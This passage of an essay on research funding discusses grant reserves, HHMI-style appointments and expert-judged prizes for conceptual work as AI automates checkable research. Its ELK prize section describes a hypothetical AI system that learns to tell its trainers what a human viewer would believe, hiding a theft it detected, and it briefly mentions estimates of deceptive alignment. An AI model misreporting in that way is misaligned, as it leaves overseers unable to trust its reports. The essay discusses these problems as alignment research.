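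The group first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It argued that this would create a two-tier system in which the laboratories get ahead of everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject, as The Indian Express reported in *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI had said from the start that the group would not advise on the pace of its internal work. The company then published the 722 manuscripts, all of them from an internal model, and said it was consulting the group on how to release such research. It published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use and procedures for corrections and citations, but not its prompts. The group did not endorse the results. Hairer had already written that it would be naive to expect the laboratories not to bend the group's words to suit their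 publicity. On this evidence, the group can influence how a company presents results, but it could not persuade OpenAI to stop producing them in private.

In *Statements* (2026), members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Those who join pledge not to work for or with commercial AI companies and not to publish mathematical writing produced by AI. Members call those who keep this basic pledge "vegetarians" and those who also give up AI in research altogether "vegans." The association had 752 members in early October and later passed 1,000. It has no power over non-members and relies mainly on its members to keep their word, which competition for jobs may make harder. But the companies need outside mathematicians to work out what their results mean, so if enough mathematicians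 refused, many of those results would go unread.

The Yang–Mills committee has the most direct power of any of these bodies, because it controls whether a proof is released at all. OpenAI says its model has shown that Yang–Mills theory "exists" in the mathematicians' sense, meaning it has a rigorous foundation. The company held back the 1,147-page argument while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it, and the committee wanted to be convinced the argument was correct before releasing it. Withholding the argument avoids publishing a mass of unchecked pages and gives a few experts time to understand it first, but it also prevents other specialists from finding errors in it or learning from it. Several mathematicians at the Royal Society meeting complained about this kind of secrecy. The committee has this authority because OpenAI chose to wait for its decision.

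## Reserved funding for conceptual and strategic research

The Leiden group warned that automation would draw mathematicians towards some questions and away from others, but it did not ask funders to set money aside for the neglected ones. A reserve is money or places that only one category of work can use, so it does not shrink when submissions in other categories increase. The United States created something similar for basic science after the Second World War, and several private funders have tried other versions since.

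### Setting one up

Whoever creates a reserve has to decide what belongs in it, how large it is, who chooses the winners and what to publish afterwards.

The definition of the reserved category matters most, because applicants will write to it. If the aim is to protect hard-to-verify research, asking whether a program could decide that a project had succeeded is a more direct test than asking about its subject, such as the foundations of physics, or its motive, such as curiosity. A plan to prove a stated conjecture in Lean would go to the open competition, because a program could check the proof. A plan to work out what it means for a language model to know something would qualify for the reserve. Many proposals fall in between. A team building a benchmark for deception will end up with automatic scores, but it first has to settle what counts as deception, which is conceptual work. The funder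 needs a rule for such cases before applications arrive. It could, for instance, pay for the definition from the reserve and for the testing from the open budget.

Whoever controls the whole budget, such as a ministry, a foundation's board or a single donor, usually decides the size of the reserve. One starting point is the share that conceptual work received before AI raised the volume of everything else, though that share may already have been too high or too low. A reserve can end up limiting the total funding for conceptual work, because reviewers in the open competition may send conceptual researchers to the reserved fund even when their proposals are good enough to win outside it.

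Selecting applications requires people who can judge work that programs can't, and it is an open question how reliably expert panels do this, for prizes as well as grants. After the awards, the funder needs to publish the list of winners and the number of applications it moved out of the reserve because they belonged elsewhere. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the reserved money reached conceptual work.

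### How relabelling eats the gain

In the earlier example, 100 acceptable conceptual papers competed with 1,000 acceptable checkable ones for 100 places and got about 9 of them. Suppose a funder with 100 grants receives the same mix of applications. It reserves 30 grants for conceptual work and makes each applicant choose between the reserve and the open competition. Conceptual researchers now get 30 grants, about 21 more than they would without the reserve, and everyone else competes for the other 70.

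If a third of the reserved grants go to checkable work that its authors have relabelled as conceptual, real conceptual work gets 20. The gain falls from 21 to 11, so losing a third of the reserve costs nearly half of its benefit. In general the gain is

$$G = R(1 - m) - B$$

where R is the size of the reserve, m the share that goes to relabelled work, and B the number of grants that conceptual work would have won without any reserve. Small reserves are especially fragile. With 15 reserved grants and the same third relabelled, conceptual researchers gain a single grant.

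Very few applicants need to cheat for this to happen. If 50 of the 1,000 checkable applicants enter the reserve and the panel can't tell them from the conceptual researchers, 150 people compete for 30 grants, and the conceptual researchers get 20. Others will be strongly tempted to follow, because even after those 50 have switched, an applicant has a 20% chance in the reserve and only about a 7% chance in the open competition. Applicants will keep switching until the odds are equal, which happens when 230 have moved. That leaves 330 applicants for the 30 reserved grants and 770 for the other 70, or one grant for every eleven applicants in both. Conceptual researchers then get about 9 grants, the same number as with no reserve.

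A panel can deter relabelling if it recognises enough of the disguised applications. Suppose it catches four in five, and anyone it catches cannot re-enter the open competition that year. The chance of winning with a relabelled application is then a fifth of 30%, or 6%, which is worse than the 7% available to an honest applicant. If the panel catches only three in four, the chance is 7.5% and relabelling gives the better odds again. The example favours the panel by assuming that reviewers never reject a real conceptual proposal by mistake. It also assumes that applicants care only about their odds.

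AI makes it easier to disguise other work as conceptual research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based partly on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, warns that good writing no longer helps funders tell strong applications from weak ones. When a scientist lets an AI agent plan a bid around the funder's criteria and recent winners, the bid reveals less of the scientist's own thinking. A published definition of "conceptual" would give such an agent precise criteria to imitate. The UK's Medical Research Council has recently brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which may help, since people find it harder to defend an idea that isn't their own in conversation than on paper. Google DeepMind notes that such remedies can raise costs or favour established scientists.

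### The warning of 1945

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed America's wartime research office, how the government should support science in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) argued that new products and treatments depend on knowledge from basic research, and that public money should pay for this research in universities. The report's best-known line on crowding out comes from an appendix by a committee under Isaiah Bowman, which warned that under pressure for quick results, "applied research invariably drives out pure" unless deliberate policies prevent it. The committee concluded that pure research needs special protection and assured support.

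The committee's reasoning resembles the model of an employee who divides effort between measurable and unmeasurable tasks. A company can often define the goal of applied research in advance and expect to recover its costs if the work succeeds. Nobody can predict what a particular piece of pure research will produce, and by long custom everyone may use the results. Private money therefore goes to applied research even when everyone agrees that it depends on pure research. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, compares the claim to Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good.

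The report's figures support a weaker claim than "invariably". Between 1930 and 1940, research spending rose from $116 million to $240 million in industry and from $24 million to $69 million in government, nearly all of it on applied work. Universities and endowed research institutes together increased their spending from about $25 million to $35.5 million, or about 40%, though their share of the total fell from about 15% to 10%. Only the endowed institutes' spending fell, from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Bush also cautioned that the figures came from various sources and rested on arbitrary definitions. Pure research was outnumbered in that decade, as conceptual papers are on a preprint server, but there is little sign that anyone took its money away.

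The war better supports the committee's argument. The committee called much of wartime science's success unhealthy because the government had achieved it by disrupting or completely displacing pure research. Physicists building radar sets could not spend the same hours on fundamental physics, however much money was available. The number of trained people was fixed, so war work crowded out pure research in the strict sense.

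To prevent the same thing in peacetime, the committee proposed a National Research Foundation. The president would appoint its trustees from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees, and universities would keep full control of the research it funded. Politicians would set the size of the fund, and scientists would decide how to spend it. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) along broadly similar lines in 1950, but by then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Atomic Energy Commission and the Office of Naval Research had expanded their own programmes, so the NSF never took charge of all federal basic research.

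The NSF's boundary between basic and applied science also moved with the political concerns of the time. In the late 1960s the agency redefined applied science as science that solves social problems, and in the 1980s it promoted a meaning closer to basic science that makes the economy more competitive. These definitions changed which programmes it ran. France Córdova, its fourteenth director, wrote in the 2020 reissue of Bush's report that the NSF had funded many programmes aimed at turning research into products, though Bush would have left more of that work to industry. Even when applicants are honest, a reserve can therefore lose its purpose if the institution that runs it keeps widening the category to please its funders.

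### Is there a line to defend?

Many writers on science policy think the distinction between pure and applied research was wrong from the start. Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP* calls it a false dichotomy that has obstructed a coherent innovation policy. Stokes's favourite counterexample was Louis Pasteur, who founded much of microbiology while trying to understand why milk spoiled and how wine fermented. Stokes thought public funders should favour research like Pasteur's, which seeks both understanding and use.

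*Moving beyond the dichotomy between pure and applied science*, a post by a polymer physicist on the blog Soft Machines, adds cases in which practical work raised fundamental questions. Karl Jansky founded radio astronomy after investigating static on the transatlantic telephone. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background with equipment built for early satellite communication. The physicist fears that science cut off from technology can become an echo chamber. By analogy, a reserve that kept conceptual researchers away from benchmarks and proofs could prevent them from seeing the failures that show where a new concept is needed.

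This is a good reason to let people in a reserve use any method, including checkable ones, but a weaker reason to have no reserve, because a blurry boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. The Bowman committee thought its own categories were hard to apply to some projects but easy to apply to typical ones.

A bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to copy Bush today is that pure research and hard-to-verify research are different categories, so a fund reserved for pure research would protect the wrong work. Pure mathematics has almost no immediate use, but it is also the subject in which programs check results most completely. All 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts would have qualified for such a fund by subject. Research on how a hospital should decide when to trust a diagnostic AI would not qualify, because it is practical, even though its answers are hard to verify.

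The UK used to divide most public research money by discipline. Under a scheme that Patrick Vallance introduced as science minister, it is moving to three "buckets" labelled by purpose: discovery and curiosity-driven research, government and social priorities, and innovative companies. The government has since abolished the science ministry and moved its budget to an enlarged business department. Some scientists fear a systematic shift towards applied work. Soft Machines agrees that the pressure to show results has grown and suggests that ministers want to tie science more closely to industrial strategy, but it rejects the assumption that pure and applied science are separate.

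A separate bucket could help curiosity-driven research, because ministers would have to cut it in public. When the money sits inside a chemistry budget, officials can shift it towards applied chemistry and nobody outside may notice. But that visibility also makes the bucket an easy target when budgets are tight. The business department now controls all three buckets, so the protection lasts only as long as its ministers want it to.

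A funder can avoid most of this bargaining by funding only the research it wants to protect. The Foundational Questions Institute, for example, funds research on the foundations of physics and cosmology and has no applied division competing for the same money. But it depends on donors who care about those fields, and it can protect only the subjects in its charter.

### Paying people instead of projects

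Funders can also avoid the problem of definition by choosing the researcher and leaving the topic open. The best evidence for this comes from American biology, beginning with the case of Mario Capecchi at the University of Utah. In 1980 he applied to the NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research, with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but they thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

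Capecchi was relabelling too, but in the opposite direction from the applicants in the example above. He spent money granted for safe research on a risky project, and would have lost his NIH funding if it had failed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation that funds "people, not projects", to see what happens when scientists don't have to take that personal risk.

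Their reasoning rests on a model by Manso. Suppose a safe line of research is worth 10 units to a field over six years, while an untried one has a 30% chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worthless. The untried line is worth 15 on average, so the field would gain if more scientists attempted it. But a scientist who must show results after three years has a 70% chance of losing her laboratory if she attempts the untried line, so she chooses the safe one. In Manso's model, the best contract tolerates early failure, rewards long-run success and gives the scientist frequent feedback so that she can abandon bad ideas quickly. The funder must also promise not to dismiss her after a poor start, and keep that promise even when dismissal looks sensible at the time.

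HHMI's terms come close to this. A typical NIH grant of the period ran for three years, paid for a project with set goals and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI usually appointed people for five years. Its first review was lenient, and investigators who were not renewed kept two more years of support while they looked for other funding. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second. Publications had no clear effect on the first decision but a strong effect on the second.

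Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI picks people who are already exceptional, they compared them not with average NIH grantees but with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still relied mainly on funders such as the NIH. They estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from factors such as earlier high-impact papers, NIH funding, career age and type of laboratory, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. In one version of the method, a prize winner with an estimated probability p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance gives a weight of one and a 10% chance gives a weight of one ninth. The team dropped 49 scientists who had no good match, leaving 69 HHMI investigators and 348 others. In their preferred estimates they also compared each scientist's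 output before and after the appointment, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

Appointment as an HHMI investigator raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It raised the number in the most-cited 5% of their year by 55%, and almost doubled the number in the top 1%. HHMI investigators also changed topics more, worked on newer ones, and were cited by a wider range of journals. For about three years after appointment, they published at much the same rate as the comparison group. The gap opened only in the fourth or fifth year, so a funder who judged the programme after three years would have concluded that it had no effect.

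The study also found that HHMI investigators had 31% to 37% more "flops", meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before. On comparable estimates, they also published about 25% more papers in total, so most of the extra flops could come from publishing more. This weakens the economists' argument that the extra flops are a sign of risk-taking, which they base on the reasoning that a programme that merely picked future stars should not produce more failures.

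Other limits matter more for designing a reserve. HHMI did not choose investigators at random, and its judges may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI investigators also had much more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the results would carry over to ordinary scientists, or that HHMI could keep up the quality of its feedback if it grew a great deal. They also measured success by citations, which suit biology better than conceptual work. In biology, an experiment will often show within a few years whether a bold idea was right, and citations follow, but a new concept may have no such test.

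Still, the study supports the main idea behind a reserve, that the terms of funding change what researchers attempt. HHMI investigators who also applied for NIH grants received worse scores than the comparison group, although their papers had more impact. The economists think this shows that NIH reviewers discourage exploration, but they acknowledge that people with HHMI money may put less effort into their applications. In 2004 the NIH created a small reserve of its own, the Pioneer Awards, for individual scientists with unusually bold proposals. It does not ask them for preliminary results, but reviewers have to judge which proposals are bold enough.

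Funding people rather than projects weakens the incentive to relabel other work as conceptual, because applicants have no project to disguise. But someone who wins five years of freedom for conceptual work can still spend them running AI agents on benchmarks, just as Capecchi spent his grant on something its reviewers had not approved. If hiring committees still count papers, many researchers will be tempted to do this, especially young ones.

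### Alignment funding

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds alignment research through a grant programme called the Alignment Project, and the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, issues calls for technical safety research. A funder's total for "alignment" does not show how much goes to conceptual work, because it also covers experiments on models, software and theory. To create a reserve, a funder would first have to publish separate amounts for conceptual work and everything else under that heading.

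In the Anthropic study of automated alignment research by Chen and colleagues, five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 per failure, not counting the chips used to train their test models. The study valued a human researcher's time at $150 an hour. At that rate, ten people working on conceptual questions for five years, at 2,000 hours a year, would cost $15 million, which would buy more than 15,000 such runs.

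That trade is probably less bad than it looks, because the 15,000 runs would have limited useful work to do. More runs on the study's ten failures would probably bring smaller and smaller improvements, and runs on anything else would have to wait for new benchmarks. A few useful new problems could keep a great many agents busy, which argues for a modest reserve, but this argument doesn't show that the ten people would find those problems.

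How the funder defines eligibility matters even more for conceptual research, because a list of approved problems will include only those that funders already recognise and leave out Dai's illegible problems. Reserving the money for work whose results a program could not score avoids this, since applicants can then propose problems nobody on the panel has heard of. The panel then has to judge whether an unfamiliar problem is deep or merely obscure, with no successful examples to compare it with.

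Longer grants might also have kept Wentworth's hypothetical Alice, who left the field after a few months because she was making no progress. They would have helped only if she needed more time. Someone who is stuck because the problem is badly posed may need a colleague who can pose it better. HHMI tries to provide this kind of help through annual meetings and detailed criticism from senior scientists.

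### The case for paying for checks instead

Google DeepMind would spend new money elsewhere, arguing that AI agents have made ideas plentiful while tests remain slow and expensive, and that the gap is widening in most disciplines. At Imperial College London, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues had spent nearly ten years working out how certain bacteria spread drug resistance. When he described the problem to the company's Co-Scientist system, it returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked his team's unpublished answer first. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. In tests on human liver cells, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist suggested helped, while neither of the two Peltz chose from his own knowledge did.

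The essay's main advice to funders is therefore that governments should invest in public laboratories, open them to researchers with computational predictions to test, and help build automated ones. The US National Science Foundation has already put $100 million into a network of such facilities.

The company has an interest in the conclusion, since its agents are worth more when customers can test their output, and two successes are little evidence of how often the system fails. But the basic point is sound. If a field has 1,000 untested hypotheses and can test 50 a year, paying someone to write another 100 of similar quality does not help.

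Choosing better among those hypotheses could still achieve a lot. Suppose 2% of them are right, so 50 tests a year give about one success. The funder could double its successes by doubling its laboratories, or by paying people to choose hypotheses well enough to raise the success rate to 4%. Choosing hypotheses is strategic research, and it needs no new buildings. Google DeepMind says that most scientists have plenty of ideas but struggle to know which ones to pursue. It hopes that agents will help with this too, so people may not always do this work.

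The argument for laboratories also applies poorly to conceptual work, because no machine can test whether "eliciting latent knowledge" is a good way to frame a problem. The slow and expensive step is finding informed people to read and argue about the framing, so the closest equivalent of a laboratory would be paid time for expert readers. A reserve could fund this checking, which the field lacks, by adding $10,000 to each $100,000 grant to pay two outsiders to write a detailed public response.

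The essay also suggests that agents will push funders to estimate the data and computing needed for progress on particular problems, and to compare the value of solving them. This could make matters worse. A biologist can say how many samples and hours of computing a question needs, but someone still trying to find the right question cannot, and would look poorly prepared by comparison.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI is very good at extending and recombining existing ideas, which describes most published research, but that people are still needed to create new frames and decide what matters. They worry that groups using the same models will converge on the same methods, and that AI used naively to grade proposals will favor those that resemble past winners. They want funders to support unorthodox methods, independent reimplementation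 and attempts to break earlier results, and to track how varied the methods in their portfolios are. Few funders do this, and the paper adds that political and institutional incentives often reward the opposite.

This is an opinion piece by scientists, some of whom build such AI systems, and it gives no evidence that a more varied portfolio produces better science. Tracking would still be useful, because a funder that recorded the methods in its portfolio every year would see a narrowing in time to act, whereas the NSF's changing definitions became clear mainly to historians. But unorthodox methods and conceptual work overlap only in part, since an unusual new proof technique may be as easy to check as a standard one.

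### Protection from volume, not from scrutiny

The most serious complaint about reserves is that they protect bad work. A weak proposal has to beat only other conceptual proposals, rather than strong ones from every field, and the judges may share the applicant's assumptions and want their own subject to grow. No automatic check will later expose a bad funding decision. If 30 grants are available every year and only 12 good proposals arrive, a panel under pressure to spend the budget will fund 18 poor ones.

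The simplest answer to the last problem is to let the panel carry unspent money into the next year, so that nobody loses by being strict. Time limits help with the other problems. A medical committee whose report appears alongside the Bowman committee's in Bush's report proposed grants of one to ten years, with talks about renewal well before the end. It also proposed that general funds for medical schools be reviewed periodically and subject to cancellation. HHMI combines patience with a real possibility of dismissal by making its first review lenient and its second stricter.

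The right grant length is harder to set for conceptual work than for biology. The gap between HHMI investigators and other scientists took four or five years to appear, and readers took longer than that to take up Galois's ideas. A funder cannot support every researcher for fifteen years because a few may need that long, but it can judge different things at different times. After three years, a panel might ask whether the researcher has stated the problem more clearly, dropped failed ideas and answered critics. It would wait until year eight or ten to ask whether others use the work, and would use the answer more to decide the next grant or the size of the whole reserve than to judge the past grant.

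Outside judges reduce the risk that a small group of insiders will approve one another's work. HHMI's reviewers were eminent scientists who could not be HHMI investigators, and they looked at no more than five papers by each scientist under review, which kept them from being swayed by the number of publications. For alignment, a panel might include a philosopher, a statistician and someone who runs AI systems in a hospital, alongside alignment researchers. The outsiders would not always see why a problem matters, but they could tell when an applicant was unable to explain it. This review takes a lot of time from the few people whose judgement is worth having.

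A funder starting now could also make its reserve much easier to evaluate than HHMI's programme was. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the scientists HHMI narrowly turned down, and HHMI's judges gave letter grades, which were too coarse for economists to compare scientists just above and just below the line. The new funder could score every proposal on a fine scale, keep the records of those that barely missed, and ask experts ten years later to rate both groups' work without knowing who had won. With 30 grants a year, five rounds would give 150 funded researchers, about twice as many as the HHMI study had. If the winners' work was no better than that of the near misses, the funder would have good reason to shrink the reserve or change its judges.

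## Prizes judged by experts

A prize pays researchers after they have done the work, so the judges can read what they produced, whereas a reserve's panel has to judge what people promise to do. But the researcher takes on more risk with a prize, having to find the time and money first and possibly winning nothing. Several organisations have run contests for conceptual work on AI since 2017. These attracted plenty of entries for modest sums, but the organisers were often unsure they had picked the right winners.

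### Paying for answers, arguments or lasting influence

Organisers can design a prize in three ways. In a question prize, they state a problem in advance and pay whoever solves it. In an essay prize, they name a topic and pay for the best arguments submitted by a deadline. In a retrospective award, they reward work that is already several years old and has turned out to matter.

Question prizes suit automatically checkable work best, because the organisers have to say beforehand what would count as a solution. If they can define it exactly, a program can often check entries, and AI agents can then work towards passing that test. Conceptual research usually starts before anyone can write such a test.

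*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a contest with a scored track and a paper track. The scored track asked for software that could solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that people can solve without training. Between March and November 2025, 1,455 teams sent it 15,154 entries, while the paper track received 90. Teams entered the scored track about ten times each, which explains much of the gap, but there were still 16 teams for every paper. The number of papers had nearly doubled from 47 the year before, while the scored track stayed about the same size. The organisers liked the papers enough to add five runner-up prizes. So a paper prize can grow beside a much larger scored contest, although papers about a benchmark only roughly indicate interest in conceptual work.

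Retrospective awards suit hard-to-verify research best because their judges have the most evidence. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao says that scientists don't know how to judge ideas at the scale on which AI now produces them. He doubts that anyone can grade an achievement in isolation, because its value depends on what later researchers do with it. Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted their positions less accurately, and it became more accurate only after Kepler improved it decades later. A jury meeting when Copernicus published would have had good reasons to reward a follower of Ptolemy.

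But a retrospective award comes too late to pay for the work. Suppose a foundation promises $100,000, payable in ten years, for the best conceptual paper written this year. At 5% interest, that is worth about $61,000 today. An author who gives herself a one in ten chance of winning would value it at about $6,000, or about a week's pay at $150 an hour. Lasting influence is also partly luck. Tao's example is base ten, which people use mainly because everyone else does. Judges looking back can mistake early popularity for merit, and they are likely to miss a good idea that nobody took up.

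### A prize for surviving objections

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit led by Paul Christiano, ran a prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In one example of the problem, an AI system watches a diamond in a vault through a camera, and a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The system may have detected the theft, but if its trainers reward answers that look right to them, it may learn to say whatever a person watching the video would believe.

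The Alignment Research Center tested entries against objections because nobody knew how to recognise a complete solution. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a situation that together defeated every method proposed so far. An entry earned at least $5,000 if it coped with all nine, so that the judges needed a new objection to break it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that the centre had not considered and that either looked especially promising or took a new idea to break.

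Sam Marks's winning entry considered a thief who repeats the same theft, raising a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video and no viewer could notice. An honest system would say nearly the same thing about the last two attempts, because almost nothing in the vault has changed. A system that repeats what a viewer would believe would report a theft every time until the last attempt, then declare the diamond safe. Marks proposed penalising such jumps. The judges replied that honest answers might jump too, because the system might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. That objection was not on the list, so Marks won a prize. Entrants who suggested rewarding varied answers earned an honourable mention at most, because the list already included the objection that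 the system could vary its answers at random.

The centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, and nobody won the $50,000. A few entries contained tricks or objections new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The organisers admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and they warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. The centre's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 8 winners among 25 entrants in the first batch, a much higher rate than in the contest as a whole. Part of the drop may come from the rules, since each new objection the centre posted made it harder for later entries to win.

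The method gave experts a more precise test than asking whether a proposal was good. But the centre first had to do the conceptual work of stating the problem and collecting objections, and entrants who thought the problem badly framed had little to gain.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a way to find potential staff for the centre. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later joined it, and Marks went on to do alignment research at Anthropic. The prize can't fully explain such careers, since Hilton was already a researcher at OpenAI.

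### Essay contests and their judges

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in an essay prize on two questions, of which each essay addressed one (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Entrants could estimate how likely it was that AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost would exist by 2043. Alternatively, they could estimate the chance that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe by losing control of such a system, if it arrived by 2070. A screening panel read every essay without knowing the author and removed only those not written in good faith. Judges then chose at least 24 finalists and six winners. Two thirds of the mark depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs about these probabilities, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts behind them. The foundation kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could tailor an essay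 to one judge's beliefs.

When essays are judged by how far they change minds, an essay that gives much better reasons for what the judges already think earns little, and a persuasive mistake scores as well as a persuasive truth. But this standard did lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, to pay people who disagreed with it. Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many in the field feared, and one put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1%. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, stressed that the judges did not endorse every conclusion. He could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing other winners, and he asked researchers not to treat the results as a guide to the best topics.

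The contest drew 135 entries, so the average payout was $1,667 per entry. If an essay took 60 hours to write, that comes to about $28 an hour. People who enter such contests must therefore care about the topic or their reputation, or overestimate their chances. Such a contest attracts work from people who already have an income, but it can't keep many researchers in a field.

The foundation also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that had ended in 2022. This was in effect a small retrospective award. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. The foundation already knew the institute well, since it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for its future research.

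In 2024, Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* announced $25,000 in prizes, including $10,000 for the winner. The judges changed this plan after reading the 90 entries. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, they agreed more on which four essays were best than on their order, so they split $20,000 among the four based on their average views, with prizes from $3,000 to $7,000. They gave ten other entrants $500 each. They also dropped the planned category prizes, because many entries fitted several categories and different people would have sorted them differently. A funder trying to define "conceptual" for a reserve would face the same difficulty.

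AI Impacts, a research group that hosted the contest, published the judges' criticism along with their praise. Bradford Saad, a philosopher, found the second-placed essay thought-provoking, but he had already met many of its ideas in the writings of the online rationalist community. Without that background, he suspected, he would have greatly overestimated its originality. David Manley, another philosopher, advised anyone who read the winning essay to balance it with a runner-up that argued against making AI "wise". Comments like these help readers decide how much weight to give the verdict. Authors also used the judges' feedback to improve their essays before publication.

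*Essay Competition Winners*, from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), describes a 2025 contest in which entrants rated one another's essays. At least two expert readers score each essay from 1 to 10, and authors can become finalists only if they have rated three essays assigned to them. A panel of expert judges then chooses among the finalists, and authors stay anonymous until the end. If every author does the assigned reading, each essay gets an average of three readings from other entrants and at least two from experts, however many people enter. Authors could mark down their rivals, and the institute says the expert readers are there partly to provide a fair assessment in case of rating fraud.

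Money alone doesn't keep a contest going. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records that entries to an earlier prize fell from 40 to 37, 12 and 10 over four rounds, and it names lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as the main obstacles. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because participation had kept slowing, even though the last round paid the most, $20,000. An entrant suggested in a comment under the *Announcement* that newcomers were discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. If so, a contest can deter the unknown people it's meant to find.

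### The Clay Institute's two-year wait

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for answers to set questions, but waits before judging them. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose text dates from September 2018, requires that a solution answer the official question, have appeared at least two years earlier in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, and be generally accepted by mathematicians. Nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute. After the wait, the institute can convene a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It does not explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates, and it normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years.

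Clay can judge whether mathematicians accept a solution by looking at the articles, books, conferences and awards that discuss it. The wait gave people time to find errors, most of which Lean can now find faster, but it could also encourage mathematicians to understand a proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require acceptance and don't mention understanding. But mathematicians would struggle to write books about an argument that nobody can follow, so Clay's list of evidence favours a proof that people have worked through.

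The rules do not mention AI either. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Martin Bridson, Clay's president, as saying that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Clay can give a prize to one person or several, and can include someone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution. Alpöge posted his proof on a personal page, so the two-year waiting period has not started, unless the institute uses its power to relax the conditions on where a solution appears. OpenAI's decision not to claim the Navier–Stokes prize changes little, because nobody claims a prize under these rules, and Clay would have to decide by itself whether to offer one, and to whom.

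A retrospective award for concepts could use most of this procedure. Its judges could wait longer than two years and then look for books, courses and research that use the concept. Such use is better evidence that a concept is significant than that a theorem is correct.

### Whether prizes change what people study

Prizes may redirect a whole field as well as reward the winners. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared topics associated with a prize to similar topics that had none, across 19 disciplines. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced about 40% more papers than their matches and attracted over a third more newcomers. But committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching topics on their past growth can't fully rule this out.

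They also found that topics grew more when the prize carried money and when it honoured recent work. Waiting ten years to give an award helps judges choose well, but the award may then do less to draw people towards the topic.

A prize can draw attention to its winner and away from other scientists. *Status Spillovers* (Brian Reschke, Pierre Azoulay and Toby Stuart, 2018) found that after HHMI appointed a scientist as an investigator, other scientists' papers on similar subjects received fewer citations on average than comparable papers did. This is compatible with what Jin, Ma and Uzzi found, because a topic can gain researchers overall while the winner's nearest rivals lose readers.

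The loss probably does more harm in conceptual research than in biology, because no experiment can bring readers back to an overlooked framing of a problem. A prize for one of two rival framings could end a dispute that the arguments had not settled. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving equal prizes to the best essays on opposing sides.

### How often judges agree

Schukraft's remark about a different panel raises the question of how different the winners would be. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much two committees' choices differ. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers. Each accepted only about 23%, so each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If each had picked its 23% at random,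 they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with nearly 900 papers and got a similar result.

Cortes and Lawrence later looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Higher review scores predicted more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Similarly, the judges of the 2024 essay contest agreed on the best four essays but not on their order.

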